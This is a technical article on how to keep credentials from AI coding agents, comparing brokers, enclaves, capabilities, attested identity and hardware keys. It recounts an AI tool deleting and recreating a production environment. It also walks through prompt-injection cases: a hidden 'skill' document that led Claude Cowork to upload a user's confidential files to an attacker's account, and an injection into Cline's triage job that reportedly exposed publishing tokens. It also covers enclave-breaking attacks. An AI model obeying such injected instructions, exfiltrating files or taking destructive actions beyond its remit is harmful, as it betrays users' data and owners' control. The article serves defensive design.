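Suppose the agent's machine holds one share of the signing key and the policy engine holds the other. A thief who copies the agent's share can't sign alone, and neither can an intruder who breaks into the engine. But a hijacked agent can still send requests to the engine, and if the engine adds its part to every one, the agent has a signing oracle again. The shares also need separate owners, since an administrator with access to both machines can combine them.

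Relying on one signer can be very expensive. In April 2026, an attacker took $292 million from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO, according to Runtime Verification, a company that checks blockchain software. KelpDAO's system accepted messages from another blockchain once a single outside verifier approved them, and the attacker compromised that verifier.

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, was robbed in February 2025 even though its transactions required several signers. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu report in *How an Attacker Drained $50M from a DeFi Protocol Through Role Escalation* (2025) that attackers altered the web interface the signers used. When the signers opened a transaction, the altered code changed details such as the recipient without showing the change. Each signer therefore needs an independent way to decode the transaction. For the same reason, a person who approves an agent's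 payment should see what the engine decoded, not the agent's own description.

### Running the broker in an enclave

A broker that handles API keys holds them in memory, which the machine's administrators can ordinarily read. A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave, runs a program in memory that the hardware protects even from the operating system and administrators. Examples include Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Customers can run their own programs in a TEE, unlike in Apple's similarly named Secure Enclave, which runs Apple's own software.

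The customer also needs evidence that the right program is running there. Remote attestation provides it:

1. The broker starts in the enclave, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of its code, called a measurement.
2. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and a public key that the broker has just generated.
3. A key service checks the report. If the measurement matches its policy, the service decrypts the stored API key.
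4. The service encrypts the API key with the broker's public key, so the surrounding machine can't read it on the way.
5. The broker decrypts the API key and adds it to approved requests.

AWS's sample policy of this kind for its Nitro Enclaves allows decryption only with a stated measurement. Every update to the broker changes the measurement, so someone has to update the policy too. A policy can instead name the certificate that signed the broker's software. Updates then work without a policy change, but anyone who can sign software with that certificate can get the API key.

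KMS applies these attestation conditions to decryption but not to signing. An owner who wants only attested code to sign can have the enclave decrypt a private key and sign with it. The key is then in the enclave's memory, without an HSM's protection, but the enclave can read each message before signing it.

An enclave protects the broker from the rest of the machine it runs on, which is why Jin and colleagues propose one for CapSeal's broker. The agent has to run outside the enclave, as with any broker, and a hijacked agent can still make any request the broker's rules allow.

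### Attacks on enclaves

In 2025, two groups of researchers broke enclaves by placing a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory. The board for the first attack, Battering RAM, cost less than 50 euros. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says it reaches protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers and leaves no trace.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended such attacks to servers with DDR5, a newer type of memory. The equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier research had estimated about $170,000 for a comparable setup. The attack works because these processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time, so an observer can recognize repeated values and work out secrets from them. The attacker also has to compromise the core of the server's operating system (Schneier on Security,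 *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025).

Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid report for a program that isn't in an enclave. A key service that trusted the report would send the API key to a fake broker. The team also extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest servers.

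Neither company treats these attacks as flaws to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) takes the same position on Battering RAM. However, Intel (2025) says that an integrity mode on some newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and it advises customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected.

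The companies' replies are consistent with the limits they had stated in advance. How much the attacks matter depends on who has physical access to the server. A company that runs its broker with a large cloud provider is relying on the provider's buildings and staff, which will be acceptable for most API keys. KU Leuven gives maintenance work and government surveillance as examples of how someone might get access. The risk is much greater on cryptocurrency networks that let anyone contribute a server if it passes attestation, because the server's operator can take their time opening the case and may have a lot of money to gain. According to Chuang and colleagues, several of these networks are now adding checks on where a server is, or accepting only specific processors in known locations.

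Some attacks don't require physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attacker needs control of the host machine and its firmware (the low-level software that starts it), but SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from such a host. With the root secret, an attacker can forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions in which AMD has fixed known flaws.

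AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a vulnerability the company had already disclosed. That answer is weak because AMD designed its attestation keys so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't endanger reports about newer firmware, and Shen and Qin got around that design. The original flaw is in start-up code built permanently into the chip, so AMD can't remove it with an update. An attacker who owns a single Milan server could fool a key service that accepts reports from any genuine AMD processor. The owner of a valuable credential can avoid this by refusing reports from Milan processors and running the broker on a later generation, on which Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack.

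## What can an agent still do with a credential it cannot read?

An agent that can't read a credential can still use it for anything the credential's permissions and the broker's rules allow. Keeping the credential from the agent prevents it from copying the credential and reusing it elsewhere later, but doesn't prevent misuse while the session is open. For example, an agent can misuse a broker as a signing oracle, requesting signatures from a key it can't read. Kenney and colleagues rate excessive permissions as the largest risk that remains once a vault holds the key.

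In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a proxy holds the model key. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns operators not to rely on that proxy to distinguish the agent from other code in the agent's container. A malicious package that the agent installs could therefore query the model at the owner's expense without reading the key.

Closing the session stops further requests but doesn't undo earlier ones, such as deleting a database or sending a file to a stranger. The most serious case is an agent using the session to create a new token, because the agent then holds a credential. That token may keep working for months after the session closes.

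### Permitted actions that do damage

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours, according to Reuters' summary of a Financial Times report.

Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

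The two accounts are compatible, since a role can permit a deletion that a tool then initiates. Neither mentions a stolen secret. A broker applying the same role would have passed the request on, because the credential was valid and the role permitted the action. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, a safeguard that works whether a person or an agent proposes the change.

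### Files sent through a permitted domain

The attack on Claude Cowork used a credential that the attacker supplied, not one stolen from the user. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated it in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. In the demonstration, the user connected a folder of confidential real estate files and uploaded a Word document disguised as a "skill", a set of instructions for a type of task. The document contained hidden instructions for Claude to upload one of the user's files to Anthropic's servers with the attacker's API key.

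Claude did so, sending a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork never asked the user for approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in a separate test the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 sent out customer records the same way.

Cowork's virtual machine blocked most of the internet but allowed Anthropic's own address because the product can't work without it. The proxy let the request through after checking its destination but not whose key it carried. The key determined which account received the file.

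Anthropic had some warning, because the security researcher Johann Rehberger had revealed a similar attack on Claude's code tool in October 2025, according to *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* (Underhill, 2025). PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged the flaw but had not fixed it when Cowork launched.

Anthropic then added a session-token rule that makes the proxy reject an attacker's key even in requests to the approved address. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere.

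The company says it used to see its list of allowed domains as a filter on destinations and now regards each entry as a "capability grant". Allowing a domain allows every function a program can reach there. An operator who approves a site so an agent can download packages may also have approved uploading, publishing and messaging.

Checking the token works for Cowork because it ties each request to the user's own account. The check wouldn't help with a service where that account can publish. An agent with brokered access to GitHub could copy a private file into a public issue, and the request would carry the correct token. The broker therefore needs to limit which functions the agent can use, as well as reject credentials it didn't supply. Rejecting those credentials also means that a user with two accounts at one service has to register both with the broker.

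### Permissions that create permissions

An agent might use a cloud credential held by a broker to request a new access token. The cloud returns the token in its reply, and a filter for known secrets will probably miss it. The agent then holds a bearer token that works without the broker and may remain valid after the owner revokes the original credential.

Registering a key has the same effect. If the agent generates a key pair in the sandbox and the service accepts the public key as a login, the agent already has the private key, and the service's reply contains no secret for a filter to find.

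| Call | What the agent gains | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|
| Create a token or password | A credential outside the broker's control | A trusted process creates it and stores it in the vault |
| Register a key or login | A way in that uses a key the agent already holds | Refuse, or ask a person |
| Read a secret store | Credentials for other systems | Only the broker may read the store |
| Change roles or the broker's rules | Wider permissions for the existing credential | A separate administrator account |
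| Change or start a pipeline that has more rights | Influence over code that runs with those rights | Review by a person before it runs |

Capping the number of calls an agent can make limits ordinary damage. An agent that may open three pull requests can annoy a project's maintainers only so much. But a single successful call from the table can be enough to escape the broker's limits, because they don't apply to a credential the broker doesn't control. The broker should refuse these calls by default and send a request to a person when a task needs such a call, as when setting up a new server. The new credential should then go straight into the vault, and the agent should receive only a placeholder.

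A permission can allow more than its name suggests. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists permissions that can lead to wider access. Permission to list secrets also reveals their contents. Anyone who can start a workload in a namespace (a subdivision of the system) can have it mount the secrets there and run as any service account there. One "get" permission, which looks read-only, lets its holder run commands in other containers. An owner who lets an agent "list objects and start test jobs" may have given it every credential in that namespace.

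Microsoft doesn't let customers give agents some roles in Entra Agent ID, such as Global Administrator, and even an administrator can't consent to certain high-risk permissions on an agent's behalf. Microsoft reasons that many of these powers were designed on the assumption that a human administrator would use them with careful intent.

Compass Security (2026) tested the restrictions by trying to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 resources. Microsoft's system refused 97 and allowed 944, including six that the testers classed as dangerous. Most of the 944 may be harmless, so that count isn't a failure rate. More seriously, some allowed permissions had nearly the same effect as blocked ones. For example, Microsoft blocked one permission to manage applications but allowed a similar one that lets its holder add credentials to them. The company says its list will change, so it may since have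 closed some of these gaps.

Roles for managing agents can also be too broad. According to The Hacker News (2026), Entra's role for administering agents let its holder take ownership of service identities unrelated to agents, along with their permissions. Microsoft fixed this on 9 April 2026, after a private report on 1 March.

A pipeline can undo the separation between an agent and a credential without anyone changing a permission. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used Claude to sort incoming GitHub issues. The sorting job had no access to the secrets for publishing releases, but it could influence a nightly release job that did (Willison, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown actor reportedly used prompt injection and this connection to obtain publishing credentials.

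On 17 February 2026, someone used a valid token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline that installed another program, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Cline withdrew the release and revoked the token the same day, and found no evidence that user data had leaked. Checking the sorting job's own permissions would not have revealed the problem.

### Checking a policy for these permissions

An owner can check a broker's policy by asking three questions about every call it allows:

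1. Could the reply contain a credential?
2. Could the call change who may do what, including the broker's own rules?
3. Could the call change anything that a program with more rights will later read or run?

If any answer is yes, the broker should refuse the call or send it to a person. Allowing a short list of calls is safer than blocking a list of dangerous ones, because a block list misses near-equivalents, as in Microsoft's case. Kubernetes warns of a similar problem with wildcards, which also cover types of object that don't exist yet.

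The check has to cover permissions an agent inherits. Compass Security found that these don't appear when an administrator looks up the agent's identity in Entra. Each blueprint's account could also create new agent identities, whether or not the administration tools showed that permission.

Software can do part of this work. AWS offers one check that detects any access a new policy grants beyond a reference policy, and another that looks for critical permissions the owner has named. In AWS's example, a policy fails because it would let its holder stop or delete the audit log. A developer can run both checks automatically on every proposed change.

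According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, an owner can also name a resource and check which actions have access to it. This suits a vault, because the owner doesn't have to think of every action that might read it. None of these checks would detect that a script the agent edits today will run tonight in a job with publishing rights, so someone still has to trace what each pipeline reads.

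When agents delegate, the owner must also decide which agents may pass permissions on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "meta-permissions", which limit what an agent can grant to others. An agent may use a permission competently but judge poorly which other agents to trust with it, so the paper suggests that an outside verifier approve the transfer.

### GitHub's staged writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows, for instance, lets the agent's job read from GitHub but not write to it, to keep a hijacked agent from flooding a project with pointless issues. When the agent asks to open an issue or a pull request, the system saves the request in a buffer.

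After the agent finishes, software checks the buffer against fixed rules. The workflow's author chooses which kinds of write to allow, and most kinds have a default limit. A run can create one pull request unless the author raises the limit, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists default limits of 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes for the pull request's changes. The software also removes secrets and unapproved web addresses. Separate jobs, each with write permission only for its own kind of operation, then carry out the approved requests.

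A second AI agent checks the output for leaked secrets and malicious code before anything reaches GitHub. It has no write permission, but it can stop the whole run. This check is less dependable than the fixed rules because one injection could conceivably mislead both agents. The second agent normally uses the same AI engine as the first, and it reads text that a stranger's instructions may have shaped.

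By default, GitHub refuses changes to files that could affect later runs, such as lists of required packages, instruction files for agents, and the folder that defines a project's pipelines. An author can instead have such changes go to a person for review. Pull requests from these agents also don't start the project's automated tests by default, so the agent's code doesn't run there before someone has looked at it. The first default blocks package updates, which are a common task for agents, and the second may leave a reviewer to judge a change without test results.

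In public repositories, GitHub also hides text from the agent by default if the person who wrote it isn't an owner, member or collaborator. This would stop many injections, but an agent that sorts issues from the public, like Cline's, can't do its job with that setting on.

The protection depends on which writes the workflow's author allows. The options in GitHub's *Safe Outputs* include merging a pull request, approving a waiting pipeline run and starting another workflow. If that other workflow holds a deployment key, permission to start it can also give the agent some of the key's authority. GitHub notes that some outputs take effect without review, depending on the configuration.

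Staging also delays the results. The agent receives an identifier for the queued request instead of the finished issue or pull request, so it can't see how the service responds to a change and correct mistakes in the same run. If one operation fails, the system doesn't roll back those that already succeeded. Staging therefore suits pull requests better than work on a live server.

### What people approve

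Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, but most of the commands an agent asks about are harmless, so that figure is not an error rate. Experienced users approved automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often.

One remedy for inattention is to ask for permission less often. When Anthropic put commands in a sandbox where most could run without approval, prompts fell by 84%.

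Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which handles routine approvals, blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it also misses some overeager actions. Its miss rate may be acceptable for stray file edits inside a sandbox. It is far too high for calls that create credentials, which a fixed rule can refuse every time.

Kenney and colleagues would require a person to approve transfers, deletions, external publication, privilege changes, bulk exports, changes to production systems and expensive calls. Apart from publication, these actions should be uncommon in ordinary coding work, so the person would get few requests and might read them before approving them.

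The wording of the request also matters. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares agents with mobile phones, whose users tend to grant apps more access than they need, and recommends permissions that are specific, understandable and tied to observable behavior. A person asked to approve "Create a token that can write to 40 repositories for a year" can see what to object to, but may not see it in a long shell command with the same effect. Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users, who are mostly not programmers, to judge shell commands. It recommends that administrators set absolute limits for these users instead.

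### How finely a broker can judge a request

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe how a restriction can disappear between systems. A user wants an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The agent's credential says only that it may send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. A broker can restore some of the original restriction, depending on how much of the request it examines:

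| What the broker also checks | What this stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Requests to other services | Deleting the mailbox |
| Method and path | Deleting messages | Mail to anyone |
| Recipient | Mail to a stranger | The wrong document, sent to Alice |
| Number and size | A bulk export | One harmful message |
| Exact text | Any change to the approved summary | A summary that was misleading when the user approved it |

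Finer checks require building knowledge of each service into the broker. Rules about paths barely restrict requests to GitHub's GraphQL interface, for instance, because it accepts every kind of request at a single address, so the broker has to interpret the request body. The checks also need maintenance, since a remote tool can change what it does without changing how a program calls it.

A broker that judges each request separately can miss harm that comes from several requests combined. Wei and Xiong give the example of two agents that are each allowed to make one purchase and together make two. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a series of authorized calls whose combined effect exceeds what the owner intended. A broker can catch some of these by keeping a record of the session. For example,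 it could block public posts once an agent has read a private repository, but that would also stop an agent whose job is to write public documentation from private design notes.

Some researchers derive the rules from the task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two such systems. Conseca generates a policy for each task. CapScope uses only trusted input to set an upper limit on the whole task's authority, then checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. A web page the agent reads later therefore can't raise the limit, but it can still lead the agent to misuse the authority the limit allows. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cautions that an estimate of what a task needs can be too narrow or too broad, and that injected instructions can use any unneeded permissions.

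Wei and Xiong propose defining permissions by their effects, such as which data the agent may disclose and to whom, what it may change and how much it may spend. These effects are closer to what an owner cares about than a list of tools. They prove that enforcement works if the description of each tool's effects is accurate, but they have not measured the approach in a deployed system. They also point out that an agent could write a report locally or send the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the plan to use the outside service would still be excessive, because the task didn't require disclosing the records.

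No check of a request can establish why the agent made it. If an agent asks GitHub to delete the branch `old-login`, the request is identical whether the developer wanted the branch gone or a web page suggested deleting it. The broker can confirm that the project has already merged the branch's changes, which makes the deletion less harmful, but not that the developer wanted it.

An owner can sometimes limit the harm an agent can do, whatever its purpose, by blocking actions that are hard to reverse. For example, Cowork has a folder setting that lets Claude read and write files but not delete them, though Claude could presumably still destroy a file's contents by overwriting it.

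## Which design suits which task?

Suppose a company sells a billing library, and a customer reports that some invoices show the wrong total. An agent looks up the affected invoices in a database, fixes the bug and opens a pull request on GitHub. After someone merges the change, a person or a program has to publish the new version on npm.

Fixing the code needs no credential unless the build downloads a private package. The other steps need a database password, a GitHub token, an npm token and the private key that signs the company's releases. No single design handles all these steps well. A broker suits the pull request, a query tool outside the sandbox suits the database, and publishing belongs in a separate job that the agent can't start. To see why, assume the customer's report contains a prompt injection and an attacker now controls the agent.

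### One task, five designs

**Secrets in the environment** take minutes to set up and work with everything, including database programs that expect a password in a variable. But the agent can read all the credentials, so the attacker can copy them and use them weeks later to publish a malicious version of the library, when nobody would connect it with the bug report. The company has to trust the model and every package the build installs.

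**A broker** gives the agent placeholders and replaces them with the real credentials outside the sandbox. The pull request is easy because GitHub accepts a token in a header. Docker documents the same approach for private packages, where npm sends a placeholder to GitHub's package registry and the proxy on the host replaces it. The database is harder because most databases use their own protocols instead of HTTP, and some have the client prove that it knows the password without sending it, so the broker has nothing to replace. The company can instead run a small query tool outside the sandbox that holds the password and runs the agent's invoice queries.

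Delay is rarely a good reason to avoid a broker. A job with 200 HTTP requests would take only 0.03 seconds longer at the rate measured for CapSeal in local tests. Setting one up takes longer. The healthcare company in Maiti's study went through three generations of machine images between 3 February and 9 March 2026, and its target design, which includes a credential proxy, came after those.

**Capabilities** could limit the agent to one customer's invoices and one pull request. An attacker who asks for another customer's invoices would be refused. But a broker usually has to translate the capability for ordinary databases and code hosts, and somebody has to work out the scope before the agent has found the bug.

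**Attested identity** removes stored passwords where services support federation. But if the company attests the whole agent, an attacker can keep renewing the agent's credentials while the session lasts.

A hardware key protects the release signature but does little for the database password or the npm token. An attacker who can reach the signer can still get a malicious package signed and distribute it later.

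In every design, the attacker keeps any data they managed to send out during the session.

| Design | What the agent can read | Attacker's gain during the session | Attacker's gain afterwards | What the owner has to trust | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets in the environment | All the credentials | Everything they permit | The same, until someone revokes them | The model and all code in the sandbox | Almost none at first |
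| Broker | Placeholders and replies | Any request the rules allow | Any new credential created in the session | The broker and its isolation | Certificates, host rules and a separate database tool; little delay |
| Capabilities | Narrow tokens or handles | Only the stated rights | Tokens work until they expire; session handles don't | Whoever writes the scopes, and the software that checks them | A scope for each task, and translation for most services |
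| Attested identity for the whole agent | Its certificate, private key and tokens | Everything the identity permits | The same, until expiry, often within an hour | The cloud provider, the kernel and the registration rules | An identity server, a helper on each machine, and federation; little delay after login |
| Hardware key | No private key, but any token it obtains by signing | Signatures on anything the signer accepts | Signatures already made, and tokens until expiry | The hardware and its access policy | Works only with signatures, and each one needs a call to the device |

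### Why the designs combine

The other designs make up for a broker's weaknesses. Attestation lets the broker open its vault without a stored password, and capabilities narrow what the agent can do with a broad GitHub token. An intruder who takes over the broker still can't copy a signing key held in a hardware module.

For the billing library, the combination could work like this:

1. The broker starts on its own machine, proves its identity, and obtains a one-hour database login and the GitHub token.
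2. A developer assigns the task. The broker gives the agent two handles, one for reading the affected customer's invoices and one for opening a single pull request.
3. The agent finds the bug, fixes it and opens the pull request.
4. A person reviews the change and merges it.
5. A release job builds the merged code without any publishing rights.
6. Another job, which runs none of the project's code, exchanges its own identity for an npm token, has the hardware module sign the package and publishes it.

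The last two steps are separate because a malicious package in the build could otherwise use the publishing token. An attacker who controls the agent can still expose one customer's invoices and propose bad code. None of these designs can replace the reviewer, who has to catch the bad code before it reaches customers.

Project Navi has proposed a similar combination for software development that puts an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in separate containers. The agent's permissions are capability leases, and a person gives informed consent to the actions that need it.

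This is a lot for a small team to set up. The team should start by taking the npm token and the signing key away from the agent, because that takes little work and prevents the worst outcome. A broker for GitHub can come next. Attestation makes more sense once the team has several brokers or release jobs to manage.

### The case for leaving some credentials in the sandbox

Much of the software that agents use is built to read credentials from its environment. The July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) still recommend this for local servers, and a later draft on the protocol's site keeps the same sentence. This affects many developers, since the main MCP development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Even NVIDIA's OpenShell, which keeps the model key at a gateway, passes environment variables for services such as GitHub into the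 sandbox.

Brokers also break things that work without them. Docker's proxy, for example, replaces a custom secret only in the headers chosen for it and doesn't add credentials to unencrypted requests. A company with a platform team can work around these problems, but a developer alone on a laptop may have no identity server, no vault and nobody to ask for help. *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accepts that local agents will persist and notes that many developers prefer to work locally.

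A better argument concerns what theft adds. An attacker who controls the agent can already make every request that a broker would allow. Copying the token adds only two things:

extra harm from custody = use after the session ends + requests the broker would have refused

Suppose an agent holds a token that can read one repository for 10 minutes, its session lasts 8 minutes, and a broker would have let it read the same files. An attacker who hijacks the agent and steals the token gains 2 more minutes of access to files the agent could have sent them anyway. If the token expires with the session, the attacker gains almost nothing. An expired token left in a log or in the model's context is harmless.

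A broker also adds risks, as Anthropic found with its custom proxy in Cowork. A developer who needs one narrow token for ten minutes could reasonably decide that a home-made broker is the more dangerous choice.

### The case for keeping secrets out

Few credentials are as harmless as that token. Database passwords often last until someone changes them, and the access tokens that GitHub issues to apps last an hour. If the owner can't make a token narrow and brief, both kinds of extra harm are possible again. After an 8-minute session, an attacker with an hour-long token could use it for another 52 minutes, from any machine and without the broker logging it.

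Giving a credential a short lifetime does little to limit actions that take only a second. A thief with an npm token that lasts one minute can publish a malicious version of a package that thousands of customers install before anyone notices. A short lifetime is therefore a reasonable defense for a token that only reads a low-value repository, but a poor one for a token that can publish.

Short-lived tokens also need a process outside the sandbox to issue them. A developer who runs such a process already has part of a broker, so building the rest may take less work than expected.

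MCP's advice to take credentials from the environment refers to the MCP server's environment, and a harness can start that server outside the sandbox. The server then has the key, while the agent can only call its tools, so the advice supports the case for custody less than it seems to. Docker's MCP gateway already keeps such secrets on the host. MCP's July 2026 revision also makes remote tools easier to restrict, because each request now includes the tool's name in an HTTP header. A gateway can therefore allow searches and block deletions without reading the request body, provided the server rejects requests whose header and body don't match.

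Careful people on both sides would keep a permanent administrator key out of the sandbox, but they disagree about who can enforce a limit more reliably. Leaving a narrow token with the agent requires the service to offer tight scopes and short lifetimes, and the developer to choose them every time. Using a broker requires the owner to build it correctly and keep the agent away from it. The service's limits may be good enough for reading one repository on GitHub, but they aren't for a production database with one shared password, so the query tool is worth building there.

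### What official bodies require and recommend

Binding rules barely address where an agent's secrets should be kept. If the billing company's invoices contained American patients' health information, the HIPAA Security Rule would require it to restrict access to authorized people and software and to record activity. A separate provision would give it 60 days to notify people of an unauthorized disclosure. Maiti, writing in March 2026, found no published regulatory guidance specifically about autonomous agents in healthcare. A company could therefore try to comply using any of the five designs, though it would have trouble defending one that let any program in the sandbox copy a password.

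NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is binding on US federal agencies, but NIST has not finished adapting it to agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. The only outline it offers covers predictive AI. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".)

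NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026) is a draft concept paper from February. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

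The most detailed government advice comes from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. It also recommends:

- credentials issued only when needed for privileged or high-impact actions;
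- a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call;
- attestation that an agent is running the expected, unmodified code;
- human approval before high-impact actions.

A plain bearer token can't supply a fresh proof, so this advice goes further than MCP's current rules. The agencies also say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would rule out letting an agent query real invoices, let alone publish the package. Many companies will ignore this restriction, but it is a good reason to give the agent invented invoices whenever those would reproduce the bug.

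The NIST staff post gives similar advice about credentials. It advises against sharing a user's credentials with an agent, using long-lived keys, and running agents under a local user's account. It recommends tightly scoped tokens, with DPoP to limit theft. It cautions more strongly against relying on human approval, because frequent requests dull people's attention. The two positions are compatible if the company requires approval only for rare steps such as publishing.

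OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, comes closest to recommending a broker. According to Kenney and colleagues' summary of its advice, developers should handle privileged operations in code instead of exposing tokens to the model, run tools with the user's permissions and request the smallest scopes. By contrast, NIST's staff and the six agencies want each agent to have its own identity and credentials. A company can follow both sets of advice by having a broker or an isolated harness hold the agent's credentials, but neither the NIST staff's post nor the agencies' guidance explicitly states that the model's commands shouldn't be able to read those credentials.

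### A test with a dummy credential

An operator can test a broker without risking a real secret. The test needs a service the operator controls, a second server at an unrelated address that records what it receives, and a random string that the service accepts as a token. The string should be long because Docker's proxy won't insert custom secrets of fewer than eight characters. Writing down the expected result of each check beforehand, as Kenney and colleagues did, makes surprising results harder to explain away.

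1. *A permitted call succeeds.* The agent calls the test service without supplying the dummy. The service should accept the request, and its log should show that the dummy arrived. If this fails, the other checks mean little.
2. *The dummy is nowhere in the sandbox.* After that call, the operator searches everything the agent can read, including environment variables, files, other processes and replies from the service, for the dummy and its common encodings. The search should also cover the model's context and the session record. Planting a harmless marker in the sandbox first confirms that the search works.
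3. *An unrelated destination doesn't receive it.* The operator allows network access to the second server and has the agent call it, once directly and once through a redirect from the test service. Neither request should contain the dummy. If the firewall blocks the second server, this check tests only the firewall.
4. *Revocation takes effect.* The operator removes the dummy from the broker and repeats the permitted call until it fails, noting how long that takes. The operator then cancels the dummy at the test service and presents it directly from another machine, where it should also fail.

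The delay in the last check varies between products. Docker says removing a service secret affects running local sandboxes without a restart, while OpenAI's hosted sandboxes pick up a replaced key only in a new session. If the call still works 20 minutes after the owner removes the key, an attacker could keep using the broker for at least that long.

The operator should also try a forbidden request to the permitted service, such as a deletion, since a broker can keep its key hidden and still let through requests it should block. If the design deliberately leaves a short-lived token in the sandbox, the search will find it. The operator should then copy the token to another machine, see what it can do there and time how long it keeps working.
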